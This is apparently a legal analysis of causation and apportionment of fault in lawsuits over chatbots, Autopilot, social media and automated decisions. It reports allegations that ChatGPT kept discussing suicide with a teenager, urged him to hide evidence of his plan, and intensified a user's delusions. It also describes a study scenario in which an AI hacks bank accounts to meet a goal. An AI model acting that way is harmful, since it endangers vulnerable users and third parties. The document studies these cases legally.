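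OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the full chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It pointed to the chatbot's 100 or more referrals to help and to Raine's statement that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also argued that, if anything could be called a cause, it was Raine's misuse of the product. The company said he lacked the parental permission that the terms required, used the chatbot for a forbidden purpose and got around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

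OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns factual cause, because it suggests that he might have died without ChatGPT. His parents have to prove that he would probably have lived. The history makes that harder, but it falls far short of proving that he would have died anyway. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and he had lived with his for years. The history helps OpenAI little on proximate cause, because the law generally requires a wrongdoer to take his victim as he finds him, and a company with hundreds of millions of users must expect some of them to be suicidal.

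The referrals affect the parents' claims differently. If the complaint is that OpenAI gave too little warning, the referrals suggest that another warning would have changed nothing. If the complaint is that the chatbot kept discussing suicide with a child after he had disclosed his plans, the failure of a hundred referrals is weak evidence of what would have happened had the chatbot refused to continue or alerted someone. The number of referrals may even hurt OpenAI on foreseeability. If ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, the company will have difficulty arguing that suicide was a remote risk.

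One exchange seems especially important for factual cause. According to the complaint, Raine wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plan so that someone would try to stop him, and the chatbot urged him not to leave it where they could see it. A jury could conclude that his parents would have found out in time if the chatbot had replied differently. The allegation about methods is weaker on this point, because OpenAI can argue that he would have found the same facts elsewhere.

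Misuse is mainly an argument about proximate cause. In California, a manufacturer that relies on it must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm makes this harder to show, since the company presumably expected some users to do that when it wrote the rule. It is not extraordinary for a teenager to ignore a requirement for parental permission either. Misuse may still matter if a jury has to assign shares of fault.

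OpenAI's best argument on proximate cause probably rests on *Tate*. Raine's parents accuse the company of putting engagement ahead of safety, not of intending to cause their son distress. On the negligence claims, they may therefore have to show that ChatGPT's part in his decline left him unable to control the impulse to kill himself. They could answer that OpenAI had taken on a role like a therapist's, or that *Tate*'s limit on negligence does not apply to strict product liability, but neither point is settled. Later complaints go further on intent. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents several families, says its October suits allege deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide.

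One of those suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who, according to Tech Justice Law, had no history of mental health problems. If that is right, OpenAI cannot use its argument about earlier suicidal thoughts. But the alleged chain of events began with something less obviously dangerous than in *Raine*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the conversations turned dark after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor. A developer would not ordinarily foresee a death from a discussion of Stoicism. But by late March 2026, about four weeks before he died, he was allegedly asking the chatbot whether he should kill himself. The family's case on proximate cause is much stronger for that last month.

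### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first American ruling on a death linked to a chatbot came in a Florida case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional personalities. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, but the judge let it go ahead, as Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*.

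In her order of May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app. That did not settle causation, because Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that foreseeability is a separate question for duty and for proximate cause. A duty arises if the defendant's conduct creates a general zone of risk, while proximate cause depends on whether the particular injury was foreseeable on the facts, which is usually for the jury to decide. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

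In the order, Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. She said only that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the language model's output was speech. Lawyers for other families often cite the order for its treatment of chatbots as products. Tech Justice Law, co-counsel for Garcia, summarizes it more broadly, as holding that the language model is a product and that its outputs are not protected speech.

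Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026. Garcia's case therefore ended without a finding on whether the app caused the death.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court that December. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleged that the chatbot had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court later that month. Its complaint explicitly makes the but-for claim that the killing and the suicide would not have happened without his "relationship" with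 ChatGPT.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second case, arguing that the first covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He said that whether the model encouraged violence to others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He added that failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and the two risks may differ. He was deciding only whether the two cases could run side by side (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

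The two estates' claims could well end differently. Soelberg's estate may have to satisfy *Tate* on its negligence claims by showing that he could not control the impulse to kill himself. Adams's estate does not face that rule, because she did not choose to die, but it has to show that a killing by a deluded user was foreseeable. Only Soelberg's estate might win if OpenAI had good reason to know about suicide among its users but little reason to expect violence against others, and only Adams's might win if such violence was foreseeable but Soelberg could have stopped himself from committing suicide. Adams's estate also has a problem with failure to warn, because she was not part of the conversations. A warning inside ChatGPT could have protected her only by changing her son's mind, and he allegedly believed that she was trying to kill him.

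In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station for a death caused by one of its listeners. The station had promised a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The court held the station liable because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to the broadcast, and it rejected the station's free-speech defense. The teenagers did not mean to hurt anyone, however, and a deliberate killing is harder to foresee.

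That difficulty is at the center of the suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A survivor, Reese Gourley, claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by another claimant. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes its position: it could not have known what the gunman planned, and it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. (A woman whose husband died in the attack has since argued, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports, that the First Amendment does not protect the company.)

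The argument about warnings has solid support, because American law imposes no general duty to stop other people from committing crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient. But the claim that ChatGPT contributed to the attack can succeed without a duty to warn, because the law treats a company that increases a danger by its own conduct differently from one that only fails to report it. The claimants then have to show which answers made a difference. If ChatGPT only repeated facts that the gunman could have found elsewhere in minutes, the shooting would probably have happened anyway.

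Lack of knowledge is a weaker defense for OpenAI in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and should have told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Later complaints, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that the safety team recommended alerting the authorities and that executives responsible for public relations overrode it. OpenAI disputes this account of its decisions. If the families prove it, the company can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. They would still need to show that a report would have reached the right Canadian police force and that officers would have acted on it in time.

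### Where the San Francisco cases stand

Most of the California suits against OpenAI are now part of one proceeding, JCCP 5431. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine* and the suit by Adams's estate (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but the claimants in those two cases opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve until a trial judge took over. By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to the San Francisco Focal. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that the claimants' lawyers expected to join the proceeding.

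One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but *Tate* is more likely to be an obstacle. It is not an obstacle for two of the October claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. Their injury is the illness itself, so no later suicide or crime comes between the conversations and the harm.

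As of early December 2026, no court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a death. The coordinated cases appear to have no ruling on causation and no trial date. The nine states that have sued OpenAI, eight of them in October, may get judgments more easily. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state seeking penalties for misleading the public does not usually have to prove that the statements caused a particular person's death.

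### The professional between the tool and the patient

In medicine, a professional often stands between the product and the person it harms. Under the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed for prescription drugs, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient, and need not warn the patient directly. The rule also affects causation, because if the warning was inadequate but the doctor already knew of the danger, a better warning would usually have made no difference.

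California has made this easier for patients. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a woman blamed her memory loss and brain damage on a manufacturer of electroconvulsive therapy equipment. The state Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's recommendation. She could instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. This rule would help a patient who agreed to an operation guided by AI. It would do little for the sepsis patient, who probably never knew about the tool and so had no chance to refuse it.

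Hospitals complicate the rule because they buy and configure equipment that doctors and nurses use. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital needed the information to decide who could use the robot and with what training. The same reasoning fits the sepsis tool. A nurse can do little with a technical note about missing laboratory results, but the hospital could change the tool's settings or tell staff not to rely on it until the results arrive.

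The rule covers only warnings, so it would not protect the developer from a claim that the tool's design was defective. The developer would have to argue that the clinician's mistake was a superseding cause. English courts rarely accept that argument when the mistake is in medical treatment. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a woman's employer was responsible for a fall that injured her leg, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have it amputated. The Court of Appeal held that the advice did not break the chain of causation, because it was not so grossly negligent as to be a completely inappropriate response to the injury. Waiting for an alert that the tool never sends is a much more ordinary mistake for a nurse to make than the surgeon's was.

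## How have juries divided responsibility between people and machines?

When a later human mistake does not break the causal chain, several parties can be liable for the same harm, and a court has to decide how much each should pay. In the United States, jurors usually give each responsible party a percentage of the blame, and state law determines how much each one owes based on those percentages. An AI system cannot be given a percentage because it cannot be sued or pay damages, so jurors who blame the system have to assign that blame to a person or a company.

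The percentages reflect each party's conduct as well as causation. Under the *Restatement (Third)* volume on apportionment (2000), jurors consider how each party behaved, including whether it knew of the danger, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. A jury can give a careless driver twice the share of a defective car's manufacturer, even if the carelessness and the defect were both but-for causes of the crash.

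### From percentages to money

Suppose an AI system that runs a cold store switches off the cooling, and a shop owner loses stock worth $100,000. The developer had released a faulty update, the installer had left the alarm disconnected, and the owner had ignored a warning message. A jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the installer and 20% to the owner.

Under pure comparative fault, the owner's share of the fault only reduces her damages, so she can recover $80,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states such as Alabama and Maryland still apply, she recovers nothing because she was partly at fault. Most states compromise by reducing her damages if her share is below a threshold and barring her claim otherwise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors, gives 50% and 51% as the most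 common thresholds. A 50% bar leaves her with nothing if her share is half or more, while a 51% bar still lets her recover at exactly half.

| Rule | Owner 20% at fault | Owner 50% at fault | Owner 67% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $80,000 | $50,000 | $33,000 |
| 51% bar | $80,000 | $50,000 | nothing |
| 50% bar | $80,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Contributory negligence | nothing | nothing | nothing |

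Other rules determine who pays the $80,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $30,000 and the installer $50,000. If the installer is bankrupt, the owner gets only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $80,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $50,000 from the installer. Many states mix the two, for instance by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share passes a threshold. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers for some discrimination claims.

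English judges, who decide almost all civil cases without a jury, reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault by whatever share seems fair, and no fixed level of fault bars the claim. When several wrongdoers cause a harm that can't be divided between them, each is normally liable for all of it. The European Union's revised product liability directive applies the same rule, called joint and several liability, when two or more companies are liable for the same damage.

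### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known division between a driver and a driver-assistance system comes from a federal trial in Miami. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and kept it from braking. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

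McGee settled with the claimants, who took Tesla to trial. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was no longer a defendant, but Florida allows jurors to give a share to someone outside the case.

The jurors valued the losses at about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the rest for Benavides's family. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed 33% of that sum:

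- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million
- Benavides's family: 0.33 × $59 million = about $19.5 million
- Compensation in total: about $42.6 million

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. McGee's share of responsibility did not reduce them, so the total came to about $243 million, more than four-fifths of which did not depend on the 33% figure.

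Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The 33% is therefore the share the jury assigned to a defective product when weighing it against a driver's recklessness. That share alone does not show that the jurors thought Tesla was careless, although Florida law required them to find at least gross negligence before they awarded punitive damages.

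### Would a different design have prevented the crash?

The claimants said Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for, it checked the driver's attention by sensing his hands on the wheel, and its emergency braking covered only obstacles in the car's lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Their main experts were Alan Moore and Mary Cummings.

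In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause" of the crash. It cited his admission that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, and tests in which none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a collision at his speed. But McGee's admission shows only that his inattention was a but-for cause, and a crash can have more than one. The tests on other cars are mainly relevant to whether the design was defective, because the standard for a design in Florida is what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product. Causation depends on whether the same Model S would still have crashed if it had had the missing feature.

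The argument about emergency braking was probably the claimants' weakest. One of their own experts accepted that no comparable car in 2019 could have stopped at the stop sign by itself. The claimants had to imagine a system that would have recognized an SUV outside the lane at night and braked even though McGee had his foot on the accelerator.

McGee's foot on the accelerator matters less to the complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on that road. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, McGee would have known that he alone was driving, and he might have left the phone on the floor. He testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. The technology to limit where such a system works also existed. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla said that no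 car in 2019 had *all* the features the experts wanted, which can be true even though Super Cruise had some of them.

Tesla had a better answer on monitoring. The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and it gave him one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. A camera would have detected that his eyes were off the road, but that would have helped only if he had responded to the alert, or if stricter monitoring on earlier trips had changed his habits. Tesla called the experts' opinion on this point speculative. The claim about the owner's manual had a similar problem, since McGee never read it.

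Tesla also relied on Florida decisions holding that a product is not a proximate cause if it merely gives someone the opportunity to be careless. That argument seems weak against the complaint about monitoring, because monitoring is meant to stop drivers from becoming careless. A monitoring system would be defective if it did too little to prevent drivers from looking away.

The 33% figure does not show which of these theories persuaded the jurors. Tesla argued that it should therefore get a new trial if even one theory lacked sufficient evidence. It also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and the company's handling of data from McGee's car. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. At that stage a judge asks whether reasonable jurors could have reached the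 verdict, so her ruling does not mean she would have reached it herself.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, repeats the argument that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. It adds that a driver who is steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take back control, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that are not there and cause other collisions. These arguments are mostly about defect. The appeal will matter more for causation if the judges decide that a driver who overrides a system is the only cause of what follows, or that experts cannot tell jurors how a driver would have behaved with a different design. As of early December 2026, the court appears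 not to have ruled.

### If the driver had been the claimant

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* observes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were drivers. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders and bore no fault. If McGee, whose share of the fault was 67%, had been the injured claimant, he would have received 33% of his damages in a state with pure comparative fault and nothing in most other states. Florida used pure comparative fault until 2023, when it adopted a rule that bars claimants who are more than 50% at fault. The rule covers product liability, so a driver with McGee's share would now recover nothing there.

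However, the same jury might have chosen different percentages under a different fault rule. Eli Best and John Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, studied actual cases and found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in pure comparative states. That comparison was observational, so other differences between the states could explain it. Sympathy does not always help a driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found no fault with Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

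Further verdicts are coming slowly because Tesla usually settles, although Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that it refused a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a September 2026 settlement over a California crash in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire truck, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother in the passenger seat. A jury might have had to divide responsibility for the death and the injuries. Under California's pure comparative fault rule, the driver's estate could have recovered something even if he was mostly to blame.

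### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case in which the alleged harm was gradual. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The case concerned recommendation and design features, not a chatbot. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube as defendants.

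Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and notifications. The jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They therefore had to compare her childhood with one in which the same material was available without those features. Such a childhood is hard to imagine precisely, because an endless feed has no effect without something to watch.

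Meta argued that Kaley's problems had other causes, especially a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as their cause. The therapists' silence is some evidence for Meta's view, but their job was to treat her, and a therapist who never asked how the apps worked would have had little reason to name them. YouTube pointed out that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. That weakens any claim about the endless feed, but it matters less for claims about YouTube as a whole, because she had already been using the site for years when Shorts began in 2020.

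Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has two questions on causation: whether Meta's negligence in designing or operating Instagram was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether its failure to warn was. After deliberating for more than 40 hours, the jury answered yes to both, and it gave the same answers in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The jurors could answer yes even if they believed that K.G.M.'s own circumstances had caused some of her injuries, as Waughn (2026) explains in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims*.

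The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Their shares of the $3 million in compensation are $2.1 million and $900,000. The jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages. Because the two shares of responsibility add up to 100%, the jury assigned none to Kaley's family or to the companies that had settled. The split compares the two defendants and is not a finding that the apps caused all of her distress.

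In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, reports that Kuhl found the jurors had heard enough evidence to conclude that Instagram's design played a substantial part in the harm. Meta and Google both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that the claim is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. If the appeal court agrees that design cannot be separated from content, the claim will fail and much of the evidence on causation will no longer count. Families suing chatbot companies may have less need to separate design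 from content, because the company's own system writes the messages.

### Where the machine's share goes

No verdict form has a line for the AI system, so real cases cannot show how much jurors would have blamed it. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant read two of four scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

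In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one scenario. They did this much more often when the scenario gave the company a part in causing the harm. Participants assigned the AI a share of the fault in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and about 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants started with the same division for the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

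| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. Participant B scaled the other parties' shares up to a total of 100%, keeping their proportions the same. Participant C gave the company a smaller share than before, even though there was more fault to divide.

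If the company should answer for its AI in full, as an employer does for an employee, then B and C both shift some of the company's share of the blame to others. By that standard, 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI shifted blame to the victim, the user or both. If scaling up is fair, only answers like C's count, and the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because anyone who removed the AI and left the rest of their judgment unchanged would give B's answer.

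Even the 27% may be too high. The study had no control group that repeated the task without being told that the AI could not be at fault, so some participants may have changed their minds between the two attempts regardless of what they were told. Participants also did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors.

In a third round, participants learned how the percentages would turn into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result. Some learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as a 50% bar. Only 10 of the 258 answers in these groups (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 2.3% in the groups that learned about rules without one. A few looked deliberate. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming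 a fact that was not in the scenario. None of these participants mentioned the money. Pooling the four rules, the researchers estimated that learning about a threshold made a result that favored the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.6).

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, as it did in many of the answers in their study.

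### Judging the same act by a person and a machine

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online studies in which British and American participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. In the basic scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI at 80 on average and the user at 42.

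The ratings reversed when the user had ordered the hacking, to 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. Yet participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI. So they must have been judging something besides the but-for question, probably who had chosen to do wrong. A substantial-factor question gives jurors more room to act on that intuition than a but-for question.

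The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated that person at about 92, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same. When the story included a developer that had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer about as highly as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the last study, the researchers described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same.

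That last result suggests that an expert witness could shift blame merely by describing a system in more detail. But every scenario was a version of the same bank hacking, which is a deliberate crime, and most accidents in this field involve carelessness. The ratings also did not have to add up to 100%, whereas a jury's percentages do.

In a randomized study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality, but only half did if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. They were judging whether the radiologist had met the standard of care, so the study concerns breach more than causation. People may take an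 AI's correct answer as proof that any competent doctor would have seen the problem, even if the same system also raises many false alarms.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

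The verdict in *Benavides* fits her idea only in part. Jurors assigned the driver the larger share of responsibility, but he had a great deal of control and kept his foot on the accelerator while looking for his phone. If jurors reliably shielded technology, they probably would not have assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and $200 million in punitive damages. Carro and Lagnado's results also count against a general tendency to blame the nearest person, since participants blamed the AI and its developer more than a user who had given a harmless instruction.

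The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives her idea more support, although some of the blame went to victims, who were not operating anything. The radiology study supports it too, because a doctor may look worse for disagreeing with a machine that happened to be right. Together, the results suggest that people blame the human operator most readily when she seems to have had the last chance to prevent the harm and they know little about others' earlier choices. The nurse in the sepsis case would be in that position if the jury heard about her full ward and the patient's racing pulse but never learned what the developer had changed in its update.

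## When does a decision count as the AI's if a person signed it off?

In hiring, lending, insurance and welfare, the tool usually recommends an outcome and a person approves it, whereas the nurse in the sepsis case had no recommendation to accept or reject. When an applicant complains about a refusal, the company can reply that the tool did not cause it because an employee made the decision.

Several laws set their own thresholds for how much influence an AI system must have had on a decision. These thresholds mostly determine whether the company owes the applicant a notice, an explanation or a fresh review. They do not replace the ordinary tests of causation in a claim for damages, though much of the same evidence is relevant to both.

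Suppose a tool marks 1,000 job applicants for rejection, and a recruiter who can overrule it does so for 50. She accepts 95% of its rejections. The same rate could come from a recruiter who reads every application and usually agrees with the tool, or from one who approves the list in batches and overrules it only for applicants whom a colleague has mentioned to her.

### The European thresholds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would exclude any decision that a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice read the article more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA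 how it had calculated her credit score. The agency gave her only an outline and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges also saw a risk of circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank might not know enough to give one.

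The ruling greatly affects companies that produce scores. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company therefore needs an exception, such as explicit consent, and must usually let the person contest the decision before a human reviewer. The person can also ask for information about the logic involved, a right the Court considered further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

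An acceptance rate of 95% looks a lot like "almost all cases", so the rejected applicants would have a good argument. But a court would still have to find out whether the recruiter drew on the tool or agreed with it independently. In *SCHUFA*, a separate company supplied the score, whereas many employers run the tool themselves. That difference probably matters little, because Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning in December 2023 to a public employment service whose own advisers received a computed estimate of each job seeker's chances.

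The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. That definition covers decisions that a recruiter approves in batches, but probably not decisions by a recruiter who reads each case.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so even the careful recruiter's employer would probably have to explain. The right applies only against the deployer, gives no compensation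 by itself, and depends in practice on when the Act's high-risk rules apply.

### California and Colorado

California's regulations, which take effect on January 1, 2027, cover technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

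The test does not consider how often the person agrees with the tool. A recruiter can accept every rejection and still fall outside the regulations if she meets all three conditions. If she accepts only 60% but analyzes nothing, the regulations apply. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists what a covered business owes, including a notice before it uses the tool and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. That last duty has an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate.

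Colorado replaced its first threshold for AI involvement in a decision before it took effect. SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI output that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Opposition to the law included a presidential order against state AI laws and a lawsuit by a large AI developer that the Justice Department joined (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May 2026 the state enacted a narrower law without the earlier duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination (ZwillGen).

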